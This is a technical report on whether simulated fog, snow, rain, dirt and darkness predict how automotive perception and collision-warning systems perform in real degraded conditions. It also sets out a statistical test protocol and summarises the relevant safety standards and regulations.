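Models' average scores over the 15 corruptions rank about three in four pairs of models correctly, and their worst scores predict the real result slightly better. Simulated snow also works well, even though it looks different from real snow to a person. Simulated fog is only a little better than guessing. The result for night is poor, which is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures brighter.

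With so few models, these correlations are uncertain. If the 26 combinations were independent, the 95% intervals would be 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. Snow's advantage over fog is therefore probably real, but frost's apparent advantage over simulated fog could be due to chance.

Even if performance in frost predicts performance in fog, the two may not cause the same errors. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, tests corruptions separately even when they rank models similarly, because similar scores can come from different failures. An engineer could use frost results to choose a model for foggy roads, but not to find out what the model will miss there.

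The high average correlation may also just reflect large differences in overall model quality. The models range from a 2015 design to networks from 2023, and a much better model tends to do better on every test. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well accuracy on clean images predicts the ACDC scores. If it predicts them as well as accuracy on corrupted images does, the corruptions add little. A manufacturer comparing two recent models of similar quality faces a harder ranking problem than the one in this study.

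### Is the loss of accuracy the same size?

Comparing the losses from simulated and real degradation requires running the same detector on clean data and on both kinds of degraded data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *S2R-Bench*, using camera, lidar and radar recordings from about 700 kilometres of driving in Beijing in the winter of 2023–24. Their car carried one camera, one lidar and two radars. They trained detectors on clean recordings, then tested them on recordings made in real snow, fog and strong light, and on clean recordings that they had corrupted using several published methods.

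The table shows average precision (AP) for cars on a scale from 0 to 100. The camera results are from the SMOKE detector, and the lidar results are from PointPillars. The ranges for simulated degradation cover three simulation methods for each sensor.

| Condition | Camera, real | Camera, simulated | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 | 54.1 | 15.1 to 33.2 |
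| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 | 58.2 | 18.6 to 33.2 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 to 31.5 | 31.1 | 24.6 to 33.2 |

Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30% of the real one. All three camera recipes meet this standard in light snow, but none do in fog, where the closest gives almost three times the real score. For lidar the error is reversed, and the detector did better in real fog than in simulated fog. A fusion system tested with these recipes could therefore appear to depend on the wrong sensor.

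The real and simulated recordings show different streets and traffic. The lidar detector scores exactly 33.2 under several simulated conditions, including snow and strong light, so this is probably its score on unaltered data. If so, the detector did far better in real snow than in clear weather, which makes sense only if the cars in the snow recordings were easier to find.

The radar results support the same conclusion. Fog has little effect on radar, yet the same detector, given data from one of the radars, scored 9.0 in real fog and 44.1 in moderate snow. Much of that gap must come from differences in what was on the road. *S2R-Bench* therefore shows that simulated scores can't replace real ones, but not how much of the difference is due to the simulation.

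It also provides slight evidence that simulation can rank detectors incorrectly. On real light snow, PointPillars beat a second detector, Focals Conv, by 54.1 to 44.2. Focals Conv led by one to three points in two of the three simulations, and the two detectors were level in the third.

### Checking the simulation against a fog chamber

Developers often check simulated weather against measurements rather than against a detector's errors. *SynFog* (2024) describes a small indoor fog chamber and an exact virtual copy with the same lights, objects and camera settings. As the fog thickened, the red, green and blue values in the simulated images followed the same trends as in the real ones. This is good evidence that the images are realistic, but a detector may respond to details that average colour values don't capture.

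The evidence is weaker for simulated lidar fog. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) compared a simulated scan by eye with a real foggy scan from a different street that had a similar layout. Both showed a similar half circle of false points around the sensor. According to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), the field has no established standard for lidar fog, and one simple model is designed to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre-long chamber.

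A fast car needs to detect obstacles much farther away than 30 metres, and the effect of a small error in the fog model grows with distance. Suppose a model uses a fog density α of 0.030 per metre when the true value is 0.033. Because the laser pulse travels out and back, the real echo is 16% weaker than predicted at 30 metres, a difference that a chamber test might not detect. At 100 metres it is 45% weaker.

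Fogs with the same visibility can affect lidar differently because their droplets can differ in size. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compared lidar simulations based on visibility with ones based on droplet size. In strong fog, the visibility-based simulations overestimated how well the detector worked. In moderate fog, the two methods gave similar results. Since both are simulations, the comparison measures the effect of ignoring droplet size, not how closely either method matches real fog.

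### Artificial rain on a test track

Test tracks use real water and real sensors, but the rain is still artificial. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from two European facilities. At CARISSMA, a setting of 50 millimetres an hour produced about 31 millimetres an hour, and at PAVIN, a setting of 175 millimetres an hour produced about 139.

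Rain can also vary from one nozzle to the next. At their test site, Xia and colleagues measured rainfall at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, using a single rain setting. Average intensity along the paths a car could take ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres an hour. Moving the car sideways by less than one and a half times its width could more than double the rain intensity between its sensors and the target.

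The drops were different too. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster. The artificial rain contained many small, slow drops, even at higher intensities, and drop size affects how rain scatters light. Xia and colleagues also review an experiment in which the number of lidar points from the target fell as the rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which had altered the drops and the spray pattern.

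The rain tests on the Virginia Smart Road are real measurements of detectors in falling water, but these findings suggest that natural rain of the same intensity might shorten the detectors' range by more or less. The highest rate reported for the tests, 64 millimetres an hour, is also more than three times the heaviest rain in the natural samples that Xia and colleagues used for comparison.

### Is the miss rate at a threshold the same?

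None of these comparisons counted missed dangers at a fixed decision threshold in both simulated and real bad weather. They therefore provide no direct evidence for the claim that matters most for a braking system, that simulation predicts how often it will miss dangers in real bad weather.

Matching the real loss of AUROC would not show that a simulation predicts real degradation, because the same loss can come with different numbers of misses at a fixed threshold. In the earlier bell-curve model, halving the gap between dangerous and harmless scores reduced AUROC exactly as much as doubling their spreads did, but caused many more misses. If simulated fog halved the gap and real fog doubled the spreads, the simulation would predict the loss of AUROC correctly but overestimate the misses.

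An error in the simulation could carry over into the product. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather can recover the objects that a fixed detector misses. Suppose simulated fog lowers every risk score by 0.5, so engineers lower the fog threshold from 1 to 0.5 to keep recall at 84%. If real fog lowers the scores by 1, recall will fall to 69%.

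Real test sets are often too small to reveal such an error. The well-known Foggy Driving collection has 101 images. If a system missed 20 of 100 hazards in a set of that size, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%.

### What the simulations leave out

Bad weather can affect several sensors at once, but simulations often degrade them separately or leave one out. *FogDrive* degrades the camera and lidar and deliberately leaves the radar clean. That is defensible for fog but would be misleading for wet snow, which can also cover the radar. A test that degrades two sensors together also has to match the severity of their degradation, because level 3 camera fog and level 3 lidar fog may correspond to different real fog conditions.

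Most test clips last seconds and are degraded from the first frame, whereas dirt can build up over hours. Suppose a lens loses 1% of its remaining contrast every minute. After an hour it has 55% left, but a degradation detector that compares each image with those from a minute earlier never measures a change of more than 1%. The same detector would perform very well in a test that adds all the dirt at once.

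Cameras also adjust to darkness by keeping the shutter open longer and amplifying the signal, which adds blur and noise. A car crossing the road at 10 metres a second moves 1 centimetre during an exposure of 1/1000 of a second and 20 centimetres during an exposure of 1/50 of a second. Software that darkens a daytime picture keeps the sharp edges of the short exposure, so the simulated night is easier than a real one. A simulation that leaves dirt in place is harder than real driving, because wipers and washers would clear the dirt.

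Bad weather also changes the scene. Wang and colleagues mention ice, droplets and snow on the sensors, as well as snow-covered cars, which look unlike the cars in the training data. Drivers also slow down in fog. At 37 mph, a warning 2.1 seconds before impact requires detection at about 35 metres, where fog with β = 0.03 leaves 35% of the contrast. The same warning at 20 mph requires detection at only 19 metres, where 57% of the contrast remains. Adding simulated fog to a recording of fast traffic can therefore exaggerate the danger, although a wet road would offset some of the benefit of driving slowly.

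### Recordings that would settle the question

A direct test would drive the same car toward the same stationary target on the same track, at the same speeds, in clear air and again in fog. The car would also drive the route without the target, to measure false alarms. Instruments along the track would record the fog's density, because a nominal setting isn't reliable enough.

Software would then add fog of the measured density to the clear recordings, giving three versions of each approach (clear, real fog and simulated fog) with the same hazard at the same distances. The engineers would set the decision threshold on other clear recordings and keep it fixed. They would then compare how often the system missed the target in each version and how far away the target was at the first alarm. By testing several detectors on these recordings, they could also check whether results in simulated fog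 predict the detectors' ranking and loss of accuracy in real fog.

The engineers would need about 290 independent approaches in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 20% from one of 30%, though fewer if the results within each pair usually agree. Some of the driving should take place in natural fog, because fog chambers are too short for tests at motorway speed.

The Virginia recordings are the closest existing example. Jiang and colleagues kept everything except the weather and lighting constant and published the data, so researchers could add simulated rain to the clear daylight images and check whether it shortens each detector's reliable range as much as the sprayed water did. The sprayed water affected some detectors far more than others, and a good simulation would have to reproduce those differences. The dataset has too few separate approaches to estimate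 a miss rate for alarms.

Dirt would be easier to study because it doesn't require a track. A fleet operator could mount two identical cameras side by side on each car and clean only one. Over a winter, the pair would record the same traffic through a clean lens and a gradually dirtier one, with real exposure settings, real speeds and the dirt that the washers failed to remove.

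## How to design a degradation test and what its result supports

Few recordings pair a real fault with a simulated copy of it, so tests of a car in fog or with a dirty lens will rely mostly on simulation for some time. The conclusions such a test can support depend largely on choices engineers make before the first run. The protocol here uses one invented example, a system that warns the driver about a stationary car ahead.

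### Write the claim before the test

A testable claim specifies the hazard, the speed, the operating conditions, the decision and the error rates the manufacturer will accept. A claim such as "the system is robust to fog" is too vague to test because almost any result is compatible with it. In the example, the engineers claim that at 37 mph, in daylight and with visibility of at least 200 metres, the system warns at least 2.1 seconds before impact in at least 80% of approaches. They also claim that it gives no more than one false warning an hour. A real car would need to warn in time in much more than 80% of approaches.

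Engineers should write these figures down before they see any results, because they could easily decide afterwards that 74% was good enough. The figures also apply to only one manoeuvre. Vassilev and colleagues likewise say that the confidence thresholds in their stop-sign test are not a universal safety benchmark.

If the car brakes by itself, the claim should include a reaction time. Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated cars in California, and delays of up to 8 seconds when a system disengages. At 37 mph, a car covers 15 metres in 0.9 seconds and 132 metres in 8 seconds.

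### Choose the degradations

A manufacturer's service records are a good starting point for choosing which degradations to simulate, because they show which parts fail and how. Crash investigations add conditions that a standard list can miss. For example, glare and airborne dust featured in the crashes that led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's FSD, but neither is among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. The rest come from the car's stated operating conditions. A car sold for winter driving needs tests with wet snow and salt spray.

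Each degradation needs a physical scale, such as visibility in metres, the share of the lens that mud covers, or the number of frames lost per second. An engineer can compare "visibility of 100 metres", but not "fog, level 3", with weather records and the car's operating conditions.

Testing every combination of degradations soon becomes impractical. Ten degradations at four levels each require 40 tests individually but 720 in pairs. The pairs most worth testing are those that often occur together, such as rain and darkness, or that share a cause, such as snow covering both the camera and the radar.

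### Fix the threshold on separate clean data

The engineers need three sets of clean recordings, one to train the model, one to choose the threshold and one to test the system. Each drive should appear in only one set, because clips from the same drive can show the same road, traffic and light.

Fixing the threshold also requires fixing everything else that affects the decision, including the detector's cut-offs, the smoothing of distance and speed, and the number of consecutive frames needed to trigger an alarm. If an engineer changes any of these after seeing the results on foggy clips, the final test needs new foggy clips, because the original ones helped shape the design.

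The clean test comes first because there is little reason to test a system in fog if it fails its claim in clear weather. In the example, the system meets its claim, warning in time in 340 of 400 approaches (85%) and giving three false warnings in 30 hours of harmless driving.

### Keep each fault consistent

Different faults change over time in different ways, and a single random-noise setting can't reproduce them all.

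| Degradation | From frame to frame | Across sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Density changes slowly | Same fog for camera and lidar |
| Mud on a lens | Stays in place until the washer runs | Usually one camera |
| Electronic noise | New in every frame | Independent |
| Loose cable | Gaps of realistic length | Every sensor on that cable |
| Camera knocked out of position | Constant for the whole drive | Camera and lidar no longer line up |

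The software can set one fog density per drive and use it in both the camera and lidar formulas. It can also draw one mud shape and apply it to every frame. This matters because, as earlier calculations showed, a fault that changes at every frame gives the system repeated chances to detect the hazard, while a lasting fault does not.

Random details still differ between runs. A simulated snowflake may cover a distant car in one run but not in another, so the engineers should run each clip several times with different random seeds (the starting values for the random-number generator). If they compare two models, they should use the same seeds for both, which tests both on the same snow.

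Five runs of each of 400 clips make 2,000 runs, but the sample still contains only 400 hazards. A simple way to combine the runs is to score each clip by the share of its runs with a timely warning, so that three out of five scores 0.6, and then average over the clips. Clips on which the runs disagree are worth watching because they show hazards the system only just detects.

### Raise the severity until the system fails

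A single pass at the edge of the operating conditions doesn't show how much margin is left. The engineers should therefore keep increasing the severity beyond the claimed limit. Suppose they get these results from the 400 hazard clips and the 30 hours of harmless driving:

| Visibility | Warned in time | False warnings | Median lead time | Dangerous share of moments scored near 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
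| Clear | 340 (85%) | 3 | 2.9 s | 51% |
| 200 m | 316 (79%) | 2 | 2.6 s | 60% |
| 100 m | 232 (58%) | 1 | 2.2 s | 74% |
| 50 m | 72 (18%) | 0 | 0.6 s | 91% |

The claim fails at 200 metres, where recall is 79%. A result of 81% wouldn't have supported it either, because a system with a true recall below 80% could easily score that high by chance. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80% requires timely warnings in at least 334 of the 400 clips, or 83.5%.

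The last column shows calibration at the decision threshold of 0.5, with the mix of dangerous and harmless moments held constant. In clear air, about half the moments scored 0.5 are dangerous. At 50 metres' visibility, 91% of them are, so the system requires much stronger evidence to warn than its designers intended, which is also why the false warnings disappear.

Mean lead time can also mislead, because the mean over successful warnings can rise as a system gets worse. Suppose that in clear air five clips have a lead time of 3 seconds and five have 1 second, for a mean of 2 seconds. Fog cuts the first five to 2.6 seconds and makes the system miss the other five. The mean over the remaining warnings rises to 2.6 seconds, although the system did worse on every clip. If misses count as zero, as they do in the table, the mean falls to 1.3 seconds.

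A car with a degradation detector may be least safe when the degradation is moderate. Suppose the detector recognises fog in 5% of approaches at 200 metres' visibility, 30% at 100 metres and 95% at 50 metres. If its errors are independent of the collision-warning system's errors, the driver gets neither a timely collision warning nor a fog alert in 20% of approaches at 200 metres, 29% at 100 metres and 4% at 50 metres. A test at only 200 and 50 metres would miss the worst result.

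### Compare the same clips, clean and degraded

In the example, recall fell by 6 percentage points between clear air and 200 metres' visibility. Because each foggy clip has a clean original, the engineers can check which warnings changed. They use one seed, chosen in advance, so each clip counts once.

| | Warned in time in fog | Missed in fog |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warned in time in clear air | 310 | 30 |
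| Missed in clear air | 6 | 54 |

The 310 clips with two timely warnings and the 54 with two misses say nothing about which condition is worse. McNemar's test uses only the clips whose result changed. If b clips lost their warning and c clips gained one, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-6)^2}{30+6} = 16$$

If fog had no overall effect, lost and gained warnings would be equally likely, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of tests. It would reach 16 or more in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests.

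The 95% interval for the fall in recall runs from 3.1 to 8.9 points. If the engineers had found the same two recalls using 400 clear clips and 400 unrelated foggy ones, the interval would have run from 0.7 to 11.3 points. Pairing nearly halves the width of the interval without requiring more clips.

The same fall in recall can also come from a less stable system. If 74 clips had lost their warning and 50 had gained one, recall would still have fallen by 6 points, but the statistic would have been only 4.6. The fog would have changed the result in almost a third of the clips, so engineers should look at gained warnings as closely as lost ones.

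### Count scenes instead of frames

McNemar's test assumes that the clips are independent. Suppose the 400 clips came from only 200 events, each cut into two clips that always gave the same result as each other. Counted by event, there would be 15 lost warnings and 3 gained ones, and the statistic would be 8 instead of 16.

Frames are an extreme case. If a parked van hides a pedestrian in one frame, it probably hides the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later. When each scene has m frames and any two of its results have a correlation of ρ, a set of n frames carries about as much information about the average as

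$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. With 150 scenes of 40 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 6,000 frames are worth about 293.

Engineers rarely know the correlation, but they can avoid having to estimate it by resampling whole scenes (a bootstrap), as Xiong and colleagues did with their collision monitors:

1. Draw 150 scenes at random from the 150 test scenes, putting each one back after drawing it. Some scenes will appear more than once and others not at all.
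2. Keep all the frames of each drawn scene together and recalculate the result.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For one planner, 63% of the better monitor's alarms were correct when it caught half the collisions, with an interval of 41% to 88%. Treating the flagged frames as independent trials would have narrowed the interval to roughly 58% to 68% and made the estimate look much more precise than it was.

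Xiong and colleagues also compared methods on the same resampled scenes. On another planner, their two monitors had AUROCs of 90.3% (interval 87.3% to 92.8%) and 87.3% (83.7% to 90.4%). Although these intervals overlap, the interval for the difference was 1.1 to 5.1 points, which excludes zero. A hard scene tends to lower both scores, so it affects their difference less.

A degradation test can use the same procedure. Each time the software draws a scene, it should include its clean version, every degraded version and every seed. The same applies to simulated scenes. For their closed-loop tests, Xiong and colleagues resampled the 14 original scenes together with all the runs based on them.

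### What a clean pass can show

Suppose a system has no misses at all. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system has no misses in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1%. A single miss raises that limit to about 1.6%. A manufacturer that wants to rule out a miss rate above 0.1% at the same confidence level needs about 3,000 trials without a miss.

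The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If there are none in 30 hours of driving, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten hours. That may be acceptable for a warning but probably not for needless emergency braking, so a braking test needs far more hours of harmless driving.

The limit covers only the mix of conditions in the trials. If the 300 trials include 30 in each of ten conditions, the system could still miss up to 9.5% of hazards in any one of them. If all 300 took place in light fog, they provide no limit for dense fog. 300 frames of one approach to one parked car count as roughly one trial.

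### How an average can hide fog

Weighting results by how often each condition occurs helps manufacturers estimate how many hazards a fleet will miss, but a rare condition barely affects the weighted average. If recall is 95% in clear weather and 40% in fog, and 1% of hazards occur in fog and the rest in clear weather, average recall is still about 94.5%.

| Condition | Hazards | Recall | Misses |
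|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 99,000 | 95% | 4,950 |
| Fog | 1,000 | 40% | 600 |
| Total | 100,000 | 94.45% | 5,550 |

The average is about half a percentage point below the clear-weather result, but the 1% of hazards that occur in fog account for 11% of the misses. A driver who meets a hazard in fog is 12 times as likely to get no warning as one who meets a hazard in clear weather.

Average recall can rise even after a dangerous change. Suppose a software update raises recall in clear weather to 95.5% but leaves the system unable to detect any hazards in fog. Average recall rises to 94.5%, and the fleet misses 95 fewer hazards. Someone who cares only about total misses could defend the update, but only where fog is rare. If more than about 1.2% of hazards occur in fog, the update increases total misses.

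The weights should therefore be based on each condition's share of hazards, instead of its share of driving hours, in the region where the car will drive. If hazards are twice as frequent per hour in fog as in clear weather, and fog makes up 0.5% of driving time, about 1% of hazards occur in fog.

A test report should give the average result, the result for each condition, and the number of independent hazards behind each result. It should also set a minimum for each condition. In the example above, both versions of the software would have failed a minimum recall of 80% in fog.

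### What the voluntary standards require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but performs inadequately. A camera blinded by low sun is a typical case, whereas a camera with a broken circuit falls under ISO 26262, a separate standard for faults. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, evaluate the risk, test known dangerous scenarios and look for unknown ones. It sets no minimum recall for fog or rain, and the manufacturer must justify its own acceptance criteria.

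ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends the same reasoning to machine-learning components, including their data, performance requirements and monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less agreement than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers a framework for arguing that a perception model is robust enough, but does not set a score that every model must reach.

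UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This protocol can supply part of that evidence. The standard lists many topics the argument should cover, including sensor problems, but lets the manufacturer set the performance limits.

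This flexibility is useful because a slow shuttle and a motorway car need to see different distances in fog. But it also means that readers can't tell how many hazards a car misses in fog just from a statement that it follows these standards. They would need the claim, the limit and the test results.

### The US emergency-braking rule

The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets pass marks. The eCFR's unofficial online text, as of August 2026, requires a car to warn the driver and, without the driver's help, avoid touching a stopped vehicle at test speeds from 6 to 50 mph. In further tests at up to 62 mph, a machine presses the brake pedal one second after the warning.

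The rule also has two false-activation tests, both at 50 mph in daylight. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart in the other. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration, or about 5.5 mph per second. These tests check for two well-known radar and camera errors, but they can't establish a false-alarm rate per hour.

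Nearly all the pass marks apply to sensors in good condition. Testers may not run the tests in rain, snow, fog or smoke. The road must be dry, the sensors and the windscreen in front of them must be free of debris, and the car may not drive towards a low sun. The exception is darkness, since the car must avoid a pedestrian dummy at night with both low and high beams. The tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight.

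For degraded sensors, the rule requires a warning light instead. The system must continuously detect malfunctions, including performance loss caused solely by obstructed sensors, and warn the driver when it can't meet the braking requirements. An engineer could test this by covering more and more of a sensor and repeating the stopped-car test. The system passes if the light comes on before the car hits the target. The rule sets no limit on needless warnings, so the engineer should count those too.

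NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the changes the agency proposed in November 2026, including procedures to verify that a system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts its proposed two-year extension. The car industry's court challenge was still on hold in April 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026).

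### The UN rules for automated driving

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules cover Levels 3 to 5, which are cars that can drive themselves at least part of the time without constant supervision, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They don't cover driver-assistance systems such as an ordinary collision warning.

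The forum adopted the same requirements in two regulations because countries belong to different treaties. Under UN Regulation No. 185, one country's approval of a car can spare the manufacturer further checks in the treaty's other member countries. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which the United States, Canada and China supported, has no such mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the framework to enter into force in January 2027.

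Regulation No. 185 still has to pass an objection period. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and countries have six months from the United Nations notice to object, so the period can't end before 28 January 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and a safety case, and must monitor their cars after sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, contrasts this approach with requiring every car to reach a single performance figure. A report of the forum's March meeting, published on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, likewise describes the drafts as relying less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer therefore has to propose its own limits for fog or a dirty sensor and defend them to an assessor.

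The assessor will also examine the simulation. Test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June proposal that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. It would also require them to describe how the system responds to failures, for example by switching to a backup or turning off automated driving. For a fog simulation, the documentation of scope and limits should include any comparison with real fog and the range of densities it covered.

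### Reading the results

| Result | What it justifies | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at every claimed level | The stated claim, for the conditions in the simulation | Repeat a sample of the tests with real weather or dirt |
| Fail at a claimed level | Withholding the claim for that condition | Compare the simulated fault with the real one, then improve the system or narrow the claim |
| Stable AUROC, falling recall | Looking first at the threshold and the calibration | Check whether the car can recognise the condition reliably |
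| More false alarms | Withholding automatic braking if the rate exceeds its limit | Measure how long and how hard the car brakes |

A pass supports the claim only for the software version and threshold that the engineers tested. A new camera, a retrained model or a different image-processing step can shift the scores, so the manufacturer has to repeat the test after such a change.

A failed test is a sound reason to delay release, because the manufacturer no longer has evidence for the claim. It doesn't prove that cars will crash at the same rate on the road, since the simulated fog may be harsher than real fog. In the running example, the engineers could restrict the claim to visibility better than 200 metres, but only if the car can measure visibility and respond when it falls below that, because a limit in the owner's manual would leave the driver to judge the fog.

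A drop in recall below the claimed level is a fail even if AUROC is stable. As in the bell-curve example, a stable AUROC suggests that a lower threshold in that condition, or a model whose scores don't drift, might solve the problem without better sensors. If AUROC falls too, a new threshold will help much less.

When degradation raises both recall and false alarms, engineers can check whether the system has improved. They lower the threshold on clean data until the false-alarm rate matches the rate on degraded data, then compare recall. If the system catches more hazards on clean data at that rate, the degradation has made it worse.
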